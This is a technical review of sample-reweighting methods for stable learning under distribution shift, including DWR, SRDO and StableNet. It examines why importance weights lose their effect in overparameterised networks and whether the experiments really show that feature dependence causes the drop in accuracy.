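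w(x) = P(xⱼ) / P(xⱼ | all other features).

In the dataset with five independent pairs, this weight depends only on the target and its partner. Each set of weights therefore has a mean square of 2.58 instead of 114, and 1,000 examples count as 388 instead of 9.

Such weights suit algorithms that consider features separately. The decision trees in a random forest, for example, split the data on one feature at a time, so losaw can compute new weights for each candidate feature at each split. An ordinary regression fits all its coefficients together, so it cannot use a different set of weights for each one.

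Fröhlich and colleagues also let the analyst set a minimum effective sample size. If the weights don't meet it, the algorithm caps the largest ones and spreads the excess evenly over the other examples. A minimum is easier to interpret than a penalty because the analyst can directly require, for example, at least 30% of the original sample size. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and ten features, six of them correlated with others, lowering the minimum made it much easier to identify the two features that determined the outcome, but slightly reduced accuracy on data like the training data. The method is mainly meant to measure feature importance, but it also often improved the random forest's predictions under distribution shift.

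### Choosing a method

An analyst can calculate the effective sample size from the weights alone, without test data. A very low value is a good reason to cap or temper the weights, or to use them only for selecting features. Averaging is also worth trying because it lowered the mean error of DWR, SRDO and SVI in all six linear settings.

It is harder to know whether the dependence is worth removing. An analyst with training data from one environment can see which features are correlated but not which are stable, and so cannot tell whether a strong correlation is harmless, as in most of the first simulation, or misleading, as in the second. Inputs from other environments or knowledge of the subject would help.

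Without either, the linear simulations support using SRDO with averaging as a hedge. Compared with least squares, it raised the mean error by at most 0.036 in the first simulation and lowered it by 0.077 to 0.137 in the second. DWR is riskier with only a thousand examples because it could increase the error by more than 0.2.

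## Does the approach carry over to deep networks?

The algorithms described so far use tables whose columns are already meaningful features, such as age or house size. Photographs consist of pixels, and no single pixel is a stable or unstable feature. A deep network computes its own features from the pixels, and its last layer combines them into a prediction. StableNet (Zhang et al., 2021) applies independence weighting to these learned features.

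### How StableNet works

In ResNet-18, the layer before the final classifier turns each picture into 512 numbers. StableNet has to measure the dependence between each pair of these numbers, and covariance alone is not enough because it can be zero even when two variables are dependent. In an earlier example, V was usually 1 when S was 0 or 2 but rarely when S was 1, and V got a coefficient of 0.77 although its covariance with S was zero.

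StableNet therefore transforms each feature with random Fourier features, which are cosine functions of the form

h(x) = √2 · cos(ωx + φ).

The algorithm draws the frequency ω from a standard normal distribution and the shift φ uniformly between 0 and 2π. Two variables are independent exactly when no function of one is correlated with any function of the other. Cosines of every frequency and shift are together enough to detect any dependence, and sampling a few at random takes little compute. With ω = 1 and φ = 2π − 1, for example, the values 0, 1 and 2 of S become 0.76, 1.41 and 0.76. The transformed S has a covariance of −0.12 with V, so the nonlinear dependence now appears as covariance.

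For each pair of features A and B, the algorithm draws five functions u for A and five functions v for B, then adds up the squares of all 25 covariances:

I(A, B) = Σₖ Σₗ Cov(uₖ(A), vₗ(B))².

Zhang and colleagues consider five functions per feature enough in practice, though a small random sample of functions can miss some dependence. Their method's computation grows in proportion to the number of examples. They rejected a standard alternative, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), because it compares every example with every other, which takes too much computation for large datasets.

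Training alternates between the network and the weights:

1. Give every picture a weight of 1.
2. Update the network to reduce the weighted prediction loss, Σᵢ wᵢ · loss(xᵢ, yᵢ).
3. Hold the network fixed and compute the features of each picture. Then choose non-negative weights, averaging 1, that minimise the sum of I(A, B) over all pairs of features.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The features change whenever the network does, so the weights have to change too.

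The finished network makes predictions without any weights.

For step 3, the paper replaces each covariance with

Σᵢ (wᵢu(Aᵢ) − ū)(wᵢv(Bᵢ) − v̄) / (n − 1),

where ū and v̄ are the averages of wᵢu(Aᵢ) and wᵢv(Bᵢ). Both factors contain the weight, so their product contains its square, whereas an ordinary weighted covariance contains the weight only once. The difference matters. In the eight photographs, with a dog shape and water each coded as 1, this expression is zero when the dog on land and the cat in water have weights of 1.55 and the other six pictures have weights of 0.82. By weight, 61% of the dogs and 39% of the cats are then still in water. A program that followed the formula literally would leave some of the dependence in place.

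Networks train on small batches of pictures, and one batch is too small to estimate dependence across a whole dataset. StableNet therefore keeps several saved blocks of features and weights, each the size of a batch. It adds these blocks to the current batch when it measures dependence, but adjusts only the current batch's weights. Afterwards it updates each block:

saved = α · saved + (1 − α) · current.

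Each block has its own α, so some blocks change slowly and others quickly. Memory use depends on the number of blocks and the batch size rather than on the size of the dataset.

Each saved row averages features from many pictures, which limits the information it retains. If α is 0.9 and the network is barely changing, a saved feature has about one nineteenth of that feature's variance across single pictures. Averaging preserves the linear correlation between two features but weakens other kinds of dependence, because averages of many independent draws are close to jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with no correlation are independent. StableNet therefore relies mostly on the current batch for information about nonlinear dependence.

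### Graphs, recommendations and tables

The same steps can be applied to any network that turns an example into a list of numbers. A graph neural network does this for graphs, such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. It repeatedly updates each node's features using its neighbours' features, then pools the nodes into one vector if the prediction is about the whole graph. Stable-learning versions weight the training examples to reduce dependence among the entries of these vectors. *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* compares several such methods, none of which needs environment labels. OOD-GNN and StableGNN both classify whole graphs. Of the two, the survey lists only OOD-GNN as designed for changes in graph size, such as training on small molecules and testing on large ones.

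In *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) weighted the training data of a recommender system that represents each user by several vectors, one per interest. Such a system tends to show items matching a user's different interests together, and the resulting clicks enter the next training set, which makes the interests dependent. In one training run, dependence, measured by HSIC, rose together with recall, the share of relevant items that the system recommends. After about 20,000 steps, dependence kept rising slowly while recall levelled off and then began to fall. Excessive dependence could explain this decline, but so could ordinary overfitting. Because dependence and recall rose together at first, Liu and colleagues expected a direct penalty on dependence to make training unstable, so they weighted examples instead.

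More recently, *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (Ying, Gong and colleagues, 2025) used StableNet's objective in a system that searches for useful new columns for a table, such as the sum of two existing ones. A network turns each candidate set of columns into a vector, and the system applies the objective to these vectors. It therefore weights candidate sets of columns, not rows of the table. The weights reduce dependence among the vectors' coordinates, but any dependence between the table's own columns, such as age and income, remains.

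### When one feature mixes the dog with the water

Independence weighting assumes that some features hold stable content and others unstable content, but StableNet's training does not enforce this. The network learns whatever features reduce the weighted loss, and each may reflect both the animal and the background.

Suppose s measures how dog-like the animal is and v how watery the background is. Both are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The network's features are

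a = (s + v) / √2 and b = (s − v) / √2.

The covariance of a and b is (Var(s) − Var(v)) / 2, which is zero regardless of the correlation between s and v. Because the variables are jointly normal, a and b are therefore independent. StableNet would have nothing to correct and could leave every weight at 1. But s and v would still be strongly dependent, and the final layer could recover both from a and b.

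With other data, weighting mixed features can make matters worse. In the eight photographs, let s be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and v be +1 for water and −1 for land. In the six typical pictures s equals v, so b is zero and a is not, while the reverse is true in the two exceptions. Because exactly one of them is zero in each picture, a and b cannot be independent unless all the weight goes to the typical pictures or all of it goes to the exceptions. Starting from equal weights, the direct way to reduce the dependence is to shrink the weights of the dog on land and the cat in water, the two pictures that break the link between dogs and water.

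The theorems about feature selection don't rule this out. Predicting the label requires s, which equals (a + b) / √2, so a and b both belong to the minimal stable set and both should get nonzero coefficients.

Zhang and colleagues say that disentangling the features is not their aim. Disentangling methods change what the features mean, whereas weights change only the data, and they could not train a disentangling model that beat ResNet-18. This is a reason to prefer weights, but it doesn't show that weights work on mixed features. A stronger reply is that the features may be only partly mixed. If some respond mainly to animals and others mainly to backgrounds, making them less dependent will also weaken the link between dogs and water. The background has less influence in StableNet's saliency maps than in ResNet-18's, which is some evidence that the features are separate enough for this to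 work.

### More pairs than pictures

A layer of 512 features has 130,816 pairs of features, and the method must remove 25 covariances for each pair by adjusting one weight per picture. In one group of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the training sets contained between 1,383 and 5,487 pictures. With so many more equations than unknowns, there will normally be no exact solution. The finite-sample bound described earlier offers no guarantee either, because with 512 features it requires the weights to have a root mean square error below 1/512, or about 0.002.

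Even with unlimited data, reweighting could not make two features exactly independent if both classify well. Suppose each feature is positive for every dog and negative for every cat. If dogs have a share p of the total weight, both features are positive with probability p, but independence would require that probability to be p². These are equal only when p is 0 or 1, so one class would have to lose all its weight. Training a network to classify encourages this kind of feature, so steps 2 and 3 of StableNet's procedure conflict.

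StableNet can therefore only reduce dependence, but that may be enough. In the main worked example, where V was usually 1 only when S was 2, the square roots of the exact weights lowered V's coefficient from 0.71 to 0.29. The objective also squares the covariances, so the strongest dependences contribute most to it. If the link between dogs and water is among them, the weights will partly remove it. However, harmless links, such as the one between ears and noses, may be just as strong.

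### Why would a flexible network rely on water?

Misspecification explained why linear models rely on unstable features even with unlimited data. The explanation is weaker for a network flexible enough to represent the true relation. Byrd and Lipton (2018) argue in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that importance weights determine where a misspecified model makes its errors, but a network that can fit every training example has no training errors to trade off. If dependence misleads such a network, the cause must be the limited data and which of the many perfect fits training finds.

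Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose an explanation of this kind in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. A model with many more parameters than it needs can memorise an awkward example, fitting it by using noise peculiar to that example. They suggest that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible.

Their simulation had 3,000 training examples, and a spurious attribute matched the label in 90% of them. The spurious features revealed this attribute almost perfectly, but the stable features were so noisy that the best rule based on them alone would misclassify about 16% of examples. A model that relies on the spurious features therefore has to memorise the 300 exceptions, compared with about 480 for a model that relies on the stable features.

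Sagawa and colleagues measured error in the worst group, where a group is one combination of label and spurious attribute. It was about 55% for very large models and 28.5% for the best small one. When the attribute agreed with the label in only half the examples, large models had lower error than small ones even in the worst group. Large models also lost their disadvantage when the spurious features were noisy enough relative to the stable ones.

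In these results, dependence plays a role even without misspecification. Using the spurious features reduces how much the model has to memorise only because the attribute usually agrees with the label, and balancing the groups removes that advantage. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious correlation can also reduce the error on new data from the training distribution, which is another reason to expect ordinary training to use such features.

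### Weights and separable data

The large models in this simulation failed even though Sagawa and colleagues had weighted the examples so that all four groups counted equally. This weighting made the label and the spurious attribute independent.

The reason is easiest to see in logistic regression on separable data, where some linear rule classifies every training example correctly. Let m be an example's margin, meaning its score multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), so that a positive margin is a correct answer. The loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large. Once every margin is positive, scaling up all the coefficients reduces the loss further, so under gradient descent they grow without limit. Meanwhile the weights matter less and less, because

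w · e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − log w).

A weight of 100 is equivalent to subtracting 4.6 from the margin, which is a large change when margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 500.

In the limit, the coefficients point in the same direction as those of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights cannot move this boundary. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point do not change its distance from the boundary.

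In the example of the eight photographs, weighting affects the model early in training, but the effect later disappears. The model is a logistic regression on shape and background, each coded as +1 or −1, and both coefficients start at zero. After one step with equal weights, the background coefficient is half as large as the shape coefficient. After one step with weights of 2 and 2/3, it is zero. As training with equal weights continues, the background coefficient settles at ½ · log 3, or about 0.55, while the shape coefficient keeps growing. The background's influence relative to shape therefore shrinks towards zero, and the equally weighted and reweighted models end up as the same classifier.

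This outcome requires the training set to include the dog on land and the cat in water. Without them, shape and background would always agree, so they would get equal coefficients whatever the weights. The example is also unusually favourable because shape identifies the animal perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the stable feature is noisy and the model has enough capacity to memorise the training data, the maximum-margin classifier can misclassify at least two thirds of the worst group. Weighting the examples cannot correct this because it leads to the same classifier.

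*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows that training may approach the limit very slowly. For separable data, the paper's bound on the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction is proportional to 1 / log t, where t is the number of training steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. The weights also affect the size of the bound, so they can still influence a model trained for a realistic time. If part of the data is not separable, the weights have a lasting effect on how the model fits that part.

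### Weights that change during training

StableNet keeps changing its weights as it trains, a case that the results for fixed weights do not cover. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study any scheme whose weights eventually settle at positive values. For a linear model with squared loss and more coefficients than training examples, their argument is short:

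1. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each training input to the coefficients. The weights affect only the size of these multiples.
2. The total change in the coefficients is therefore always a combination of the training inputs.
3. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every outcome perfectly.
4. Every weighting scheme that reaches zero training error must end at that combination, and so must unweighted training.

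Zhai and colleagues tested this by training a linear model with 784 coefficients on six images of handwritten digits. Ordinary training, training with fixed weights on the examples, and a method that keeps raising the weight of the group with the highest loss all converged to the same coefficients.

The result extends to very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss. As the width grows, the difference between the predictions of the weighted and unweighted networks shrinks to zero. Penalising the distance of the parameters from their starting values makes little difference unless it also noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the training loss stays below ε, a very wide network's predictions differ from the unweighted network's by at most a constant multiple of √ε.

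The condition that the final weights be positive matters because a weight of zero removes an example from the training set, while an example with even a tiny positive weight still has to be fitted eventually. Removing examples can therefore change the final model even where giving them small positive weights cannot.

### The effect in trained networks

Byrd and Lipton found the predicted pattern in practical networks. They trained an image network to distinguish cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear effect on that number. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning.

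Sagawa and colleagues tested networks of increasing width on recognising blonde hair in celebrity photographs. Few of the blonde people were men, and they weighted the groups equally. The narrowest network had an error of 25.6% in the worst group, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%. The average error fell as the networks grew, so someone who checked only the average would have missed the problem.

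They then discarded pictures at random until the four groups were equally large. This left only 3.4% of the training data, but a large network trained on it had an error of 15.1% in the worst group. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the 11.3% of the small network trained on all the data with weights. Breaking the dependence by removing pictures therefore helped a large network, though breaking it by weighting them did not.

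This kind of subsampling requires group labels, which StableNet does not need. The analyst could in principle use independence weights instead, keeping each example with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. In the worked example with Y = S², this would keep about 158 of 1,000 examples, whereas weighting gives an effective sample size of 388. It would also require accurate weights, because moderate errors in them would still cause examples to be kept or discarded too often.

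### Ways to make the weights count

StableNet does not meet the conditions under which weights provably lose all effect. Zhang and colleagues trained it for 30 to 60 passes through the data, not indefinitely. They also used weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and ResNet-18 includes batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training. Byrd and Lipton found that batch normalisation and an L2 penalty, which works similarly to weight decay, each restored some of the effect of weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

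StableNet's weights may therefore affect the network it produces, but the size of any effect would also depend on the length of training and the strength of the penalty. Byrd and Lipton object to this on principle, asking why anyone should have to adjust an unrelated penalty to get the correct effect from a set of weights.

Wang and colleagues propose changing the loss instead. They argue that the weights lose their effect because the logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows. Their alternative falls more slowly, in proportion to 1 / mᵅ for large margins. With α = 1, a weight of 100 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 100, and this remains a large change however much the margins grow. They prove that gradient descent on separable data then approaches the direction that minimises

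Σᵢ wᵢ / mᵢᵅ,

among all directions of length 1 that classify every example correctly.

With α = 1 and equal weights on the eight photographs, the new loss gives water a coefficient 18% as large as shape's, whereas the logistic loss would eventually have made water's share negligible. With weights of 2 and 2/3, water's coefficient is zero. The new loss therefore makes correct weights effective, but it also makes omitting them more harmful.

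The same pattern appeared when Wang and colleagues kept training image networks after they reached 100% training accuracy. The tasks were to recognise hair colour in a small sample of the celebrity photographs and to distinguish cats from dogs after training on ten times as many cats as dogs. The test sets contained equal numbers from each group or class. The table gives the average test accuracy for cross-entropy (the usual extension of the logistic loss) and for the new loss with α = 1.

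| Training | Hair, cross-entropy | Hair, new loss | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 79.6% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary weights | 79.3% | 80.7% | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Weights raised to a power | 78.7% | 82.7% | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| Ordinary weights, stopped early | 84.9% | 84.0% | 62.5% | 63.4% |

Weights improved accuracy on both tasks with the new loss, but with cross-entropy they helped only when training stopped early. Stopping early was at least as effective as changing the loss, and on the hair task it was more effective than even the new loss with stronger weights.

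The third row uses weights raised to the power of 2 for hair and 1.5 for cats and dogs, which no longer balance the groups. Wang and colleagues support such strong weights with a proof for a simplified problem where one class is τ times as common as the other. They show that weighting the rare class by about τ³ works with this loss when α = 1. If τ is 10, that weight is about 1,000, whereas a weight of 10 would balance the classes. So weights that make features independent may not be the best for training, even with a loss that responds to weights.

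On the hair task, the new loss also raised worst-group accuracy from 43.1% to 53.3%, after Wang and colleagues tuned α and the power. Discarding pictures until the groups were equal in size raised it to 72.1%, though this result varied a lot between runs.

In all these tests, the experimenters knew the groups and could calculate the weights exactly. StableNet has to estimate its weights from features that may mix animals with backgrounds, and it cannot make every pair of features independent. A loss that increases the effect of the weights would also increase the effect of any errors in them.

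## Do the experiments show that dependence causes the drop in accuracy?

The more experimenters know and control, the better they can test whether dependence causes the drop in accuracy. In simulations, they set how strongly the unstable features V depend on the stable features S, and they know the true coefficients. With tables of real data, they know neither. Image experiments fall in between, because the experimenters control which objects appear with which backgrounds, but not which features a network learns.

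### Simulations with known coefficients

The clearest evidence comes from the 2020 simulations by Kuang and colleagues. The fitted model omits a product of three stable features, and the bias parameter r sets how strongly one unstable feature correlates with the outcome. The table gives results for 2,000 examples and ten features, five of them unstable.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1.7 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
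| Total size of V's coefficients, least squares | 0.243 | 0.332 | 0.441 |
| Total size of V's coefficients, DWR | 0.052 | 0.077 | 0.119 |
| Average error, least squares | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.568 |
| Average error, DWR | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.476 |
| Stability error, least squares | 0.058 | 0.090 | 0.144 |
| Stability error, DWR | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

As the dependence in training grows, least squares relies more on the unstable features and its errors rise. With DWR's weights, the average error hardly changes. Kuang and colleagues also found that the weights removed most of the correlations in one such dataset. They therefore observed every step from dependence to coefficients to errors.

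The results across test environments also fit the explanation. After training at r = 1.7, DWR did worse than least squares in environments with r above 1.3 and much better in those with r below −1.3, where the spurious correlation was reversed. A method that produced a better model overall would have done better in both. DWR loses accuracy where V is still a useful proxy, as expected if it works by reducing V's influence.

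The link is less clear with forty features. DWR reduced the total size of V's coefficients only from 0.661 to 0.606, yet the stability error fell by almost half, from 0.138 to 0.073. The drop in the coefficients seems too small to explain the fall in error. However, only four of the twenty unstable features had a spurious correlation, and noise in the other sixteen coefficients may hide a larger drop in those four.

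In their 2018 simulations, Kuang and colleagues compared models of equal flexibility with and without balancing weights. One pair used logistic regression, and the other used logistic regression on an autoencoder's code. In both pairs, the balanced version gave more stable predictions, so the deep balanced model's advantage can't come only from its more flexible features. But the autoencoder learned its code together with the weights, and the code contained little information about V. Some of the stability may therefore come from leaving V out of the model's inputs rather than from making V independent of S.

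In the first of these simulations, Kuang and colleagues were more likely to keep an example if its unstable features matched the outcome. This selection makes the unstable features informative about the outcome even when the stable features are known, which violates the paper's definition of an unstable feature. They acknowledge this and present the result as a sign that the method can help when its assumptions fail. In a second set of simulations, they selected examples using a function of the stable features instead, which satisfies the definition, and the methods ranked in the same order.

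These experiments, together with the feature-selection simulation by Xu and colleagues, confirm that dependence can cause failure, which is the weakest reading of the claim. They can't show how much dependence contributes to failure in practice, because the experimenters chose how closely V tracked the outcome and then reversed the relation in some of the test environments.

### A problem with the SRDO simulation

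Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on ten inputs, arranged in five correlated pairs. They trained each model at one correlation and tested it at a range of others, including negative ones. The table gives the average error, with the standard deviation across test environments in brackets.

| Training correlation | Examples | Least squares | SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.173 (0.047) | 1.141 (0.027) |
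| 0.7 | 1,000 | 1.261 (0.101) | 1.130 (0.023) |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1.476 (0.213) | 1.225 (0.065) |
| 0.9 | 500 | 1.382 (0.153) | 1.385 (0.126) |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 1.613 (0.263) | 1.384 (0.150) |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 1.574 (0.243) | 1.269 (0.093) |

With 1,000 examples, SRDO's advantage grows from 0.03 to 0.25 as the correlation rises, which looks like good evidence that collinearity causes the errors. With 500 examples, the advantage disappears, and SRDO estimates the coefficients less accurately than least squares does. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the variance that weighting adds.

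However, the formula in the paper cannot produce these results. The "misspecification" in this simulation is x·v, where v is the direction in which the inputs vary least. This term is linear, so least squares estimates β + v, with or without weights. Shen and colleagues report the sum of the absolute differences between the ten estimated coefficients and β.

With 10,000 examples and a correlation of 0.9, noise adds at most about 0.18 to the average coefficient error of least squares. The reported error is 3.17, so at least 2.98 of it would have to come from v. Weights that depend only on the inputs cannot remove that part, and noise can only increase the average error. SRDO's error should therefore also be at least 2.98, but its reported error is 2.76.

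A second problem is that the relation between inputs and outcome must have differed between training and test. If the term x·v were the same in both, least squares would have learned the correct relation, and with 10,000 examples its error would be close to 1.0, the standard deviation of the noise. The reported error is 1.574. The relation would differ if the experimenters recalculated v in each environment, because v points along the difference between two inputs when they are positively correlated and along their sum when they are negatively correlated. The simulation would then contain concept shift as well as a change in collinearity.

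The conference version by Shen and colleagues has the same formula, so it does not resolve the discrepancy. It links to the code, which could show whether the experiments used a nonlinear term. Until that is settled, DWR's simulations are better evidence for the causal claim, because their omitted term is nonlinear and the true relation stays fixed.

### House prices, advertisements and air quality

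Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on the actual prices of houses sold in King County, Washington, between May 2014 and May 2015. They trained on houses built from 1900 to 1919 and tested on houses from six construction periods up to 2015. SRDO did about as well as the other methods in the first two periods and much better in the last four, and it had the lowest average error overall.

Shen and colleagues attribute this to changes in collinearity as architectural styles changed. They do not report the correlations in each period, or how much the weights reduced them in the training data. Ordinary penalties on coefficient size, which leave the correlations in place, also clearly improved on least squares.

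Another explanation is extrapolation, because the year of construction is one of the 16 inputs. Suppose a model overestimates the effect of each year by $1,000. This adds at most $10,000 to the error for houses built within ten years of the training average, but $100,000 for a house built a century later. Errors would then grow with each period, as they did for every method in the experiment. Collinearity may make the estimated slope less accurate, but much of the error would come from applying that slope to years far outside the training data. The theorems on independence weighting exclude this case by assuming that training and test inputs have the same set of possible values.

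The second dataset came from the Chinese app WeChat and recorded whether users liked or disliked an advertisement. Shen and colleagues trained on users in their twenties and tested on five age groups. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "like" above a randomly chosen "dislike". SRDO generally helped when the shift was large, but the overall improvement was moderate. They suggest this is because the advertising data are less collinear than the house-price data. If so, the two datasets would fit the pattern that SRDO helps more when features are more dependent, but they differ in so many other ways that they are weak evidence for it.

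Kuang and colleagues also used WeChat data in their 2018 paper, from a campaign for Longchamp handbags with 14,891 likes and 93,108 dislikes. In one test, they chose four features that had no association with the outcome and created a spurious correlation by selecting users unevenly. Deep global balancing gave the most stable predictions. This test shows that the method can work with realistic features, but they again created the dependence themselves.

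In the other test, Kuang and colleagues split the users by age, without adding any correlation. Deep global balancing matched the other methods on users in their twenties and had lower errors on the three older groups. But its errors varied more between groups than those of the unweighted models. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to differences in the share of likes. After they resampled every age group to the same share, about 14%, their method had the lowest average error and the lowest stability error. The differences in the share of likes, which balancing was not designed to correct, had therefore been large enough to reverse the ranking on stability. The resampling required the test users' outcomes, which an analyst would not have in practice.

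For the 2020 paper's real dataset, Kuang and colleagues predicted the concentration of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) from weather measurements such as temperature, humidity and wind speed. They trained on one US state and tested on ten. DWR was worse than the other methods in states whose weather resembled the training state's, but better in the states that differed most. It had the lowest average error and stability error overall.

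The same crossover appeared in the DWR simulations, but it is harder to interpret here. Kuang and colleagues measured how different two states were by adding up the differences between their averages for each weather variable. Two states can have different average temperatures but the same correlation between temperature and humidity, so a larger benefit in states that differ more by this measure does not show that changes in dependence caused the errors. Traffic and industry also affect PM10 and are missing from the inputs, so the relation between weather and pollution may differ between states.

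### Images in unfamiliar styles

Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on several image collections. PACS contains seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS contains five kinds of object from four photographic datasets. In the basic experiment, a network trains on three of the styles or datasets and is tested on the fourth. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with up to five times as many pictures from one source as from each of the others. The table gives the average accuracy over the four possible test sources.

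| Ratio of training sources | PACS, ResNet-18 | PACS, StableNet | VLCS, ResNet-18 | VLCS, StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:1:1 | 72.93% | 79.66% | 61.54% | 67.99% |
| 3:1:1 | 78.07% | 82.44% | 65.24% | 68.64% |
| 2:1:1 | 75.52% | 80.42% | 66.84% | 70.61% |
| About equal | 79.90% | 84.69% | 72.48% | 77.65% |

StableNet improves on the plain network by 3 to 7 points in every row. At 5:1:1 it also beats the best of the four rival methods, by 3.6 points on PACS and 3.5 on VLCS. With roughly equal sources, the regularisation method RSC does slightly better than StableNet on PACS, at 85.15%. The rival methods ran with the settings from their original papers, which were not chosen for unequal sources, so the comparison at 5:1:1 may favour StableNet.

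Zhang and colleagues conclude from the 5:1:1 results that correlations between relevant and irrelevant features are strong enough to do significant harm. But they also say this experiment kept the proportion of each class the same across sources. If five sevenths of the dogs and five sevenths of the horses are cartoons, style gives no information about the animal, so making the sources unequal creates no dependence between the two. There could still be dependence within a style, for example between dogs and a certain background, but the experiment did not measure or vary it.

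The benefit also doesn't grow steadily with the imbalance. On PACS it is 4.8 points with equal sources, 4.9 at 2:1:1, 4.4 at 3:1:1 and 6.7 at 5:1:1. Differences of a point or two may be noise, since each figure averages only three runs. The plain network, for instance, scores 2.6 points higher at 3:1:1 than at 2:1:1, despite having fewer pictures and a greater imbalance.

A second experiment does create dependence between style and category by giving each category its own mixture of styles. In the 5:1:1 version on PACS, dogs appear in training mostly as cartoons and giraffes mostly as photographs. The plain network reached 39.02% accuracy and StableNet 45.14%. On NICO, where each kind of object appears in ten contexts, such as "on grass" or "running", the plain network reached 51.71% and StableNet 59.76%.

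In the extreme PACS version, the training sketches show only elephants, guitars, horses and houses. The test sketches, which make up about two thirds of the test pictures, show only dogs, giraffes and people. This makes style very misleading, but no weights can make it independent of category, because the training data contain no sketches of dogs to give more weight to. StableNet may still have reduced the influence of style, or its weights may have helped in some other way.

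### Digits on misleading backgrounds

The experiment that varies dependence most systematically uses MNIST-M, a dataset of handwritten digits on patches of photographs. Zhang and colleagues gave each digit a dominant background in training, then moved that background to a different digit in the test set. The plain network here was a small convolutional network.

| Share of dominant background | Plain network | StableNet | Difference |
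|---|---|---|---|
| None (random backgrounds) | 96.93% | 97.35% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 93.76% | 95.33% | 1.57 |
| 60% | 91.93% | 93.49% | 1.56 |
| 70% | 88.13% | 91.24% | 3.11 |
| 80% | 81.48% | 87.04% | 5.56 |
| 90% | 68.43% | 75.69% | 7.26 |
| 95% | 66.11% | 75.46% | 9.35 |

The plain network's accuracy falls as the background becomes more misleading, and StableNet's advantage grows at nearly every step. These results are by far the best evidence from images that dependence reduces accuracy. They also show that StableNet is only a partial remedy. At a share of 95%, it loses 22 points compared with random backgrounds, while the plain network loses 31.

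Raising the share of the dominant background also reduces the variety of the training data. At 95%, each digit almost always appears on patches of a single photograph, so a network has little chance to learn what the digit looks like on anything else. A control could separate the effect of dependence from that of reduced variety by giving all ten digits the same dominant background in 95% of pictures. The training data would have just as little variety, but the dominant background would not help to identify the digit. If accuracy stayed high, dependence would be the cause of the drop.

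This control matters more because of how the experimenters assigned the backgrounds. They divided 200 source photographs into ten sets, one for each digit, so no training photograph appears behind two digits. The photograph therefore identifies the digit with certainty, whether the dominant share is 50% or 95%, and weights cannot make the photograph and the digit independent. Weights can weaken the link between a digit and visual features that several photographs share, such as a colour. They can also even out the backgrounds behind each digit, which would increase variety without removing the dependence.

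The network's wrong answers would also help show whether the background misleads it. If so, the network should tend to mistake a digit for the one that had the same background in training. Lack of variety alone would give no reason to expect those particular mistakes.

### Removing more of the dependence

An ablation, which removes part of a method to see what that part contributes, comes closer to testing the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues used NICO to compare StableNet with a version that removes only linear correlation between features. The full version was more accurate, and accuracy also rose with the number of random Fourier features, which detect nonlinear dependence. Both versions weight the training pictures, so weighting alone does not explain the difference.

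This result supports the idea that nonlinear dependence matters in image features. But the two versions may also produce weights with different spreads, and that difference alone could affect training. Zhang and colleagues do not compare the spreads or report how much dependence remained under each version.

The experiments do include focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network finds difficult. On PACS at 3:1:1, it reached 76.09%, compared with 78.07% for the plain network and 82.44% for StableNet. It was also worse than the plain network on VLCS. Uneven weights therefore don't automatically improve accuracy, but focal loss is too different from StableNet to serve as a proper control.

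### What would a causal test need?

A convincing test would measure the dependence before and after weighting. If accuracy rises while the dependence barely changes, something else caused the improvement.

With images, the measurement doesn't have to rely on the network's own features, which may mix animals with backgrounds. PACS and NICO label the style or context of each picture. StableNet doesn't use these labels, but experimenters could use them to check its weights. For example, they could compare the share of dogs' total weight that falls on pictures in water with the same share for other animals. If weighting doesn't bring the two shares closer together, it hasn't broken the link between dogs and water.

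A good control would be to shuffle the learned weights randomly among the examples, ideally within each class so that no class gains weight overall. This keeps the effective sample size the same but removes any connection between the weights and the other features. In the eight photographs, only one of the 28 ways to place the two large weights puts them on the dog on land and the cat in water.

Theory predicts that, for linear regression with plenty of data, shuffling the weights leaves the coefficients the same on average and only adds noise, so omitting this control does little to weaken the DWR simulations. The control is essential for neural networks because uneven weights can change the course of training even when they are unrelated to the features.

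Random weights can also be part of a method. *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* uses weights that are random functions of the inputs to simulate many different environments, and adds a constraint that favours relations holding in all of them. The paper reports experiments that support the method, which suggests that reweighting can improve stability without making the features independent. The experiments don't show that random weights help on their own, because the method also uses the constraint.

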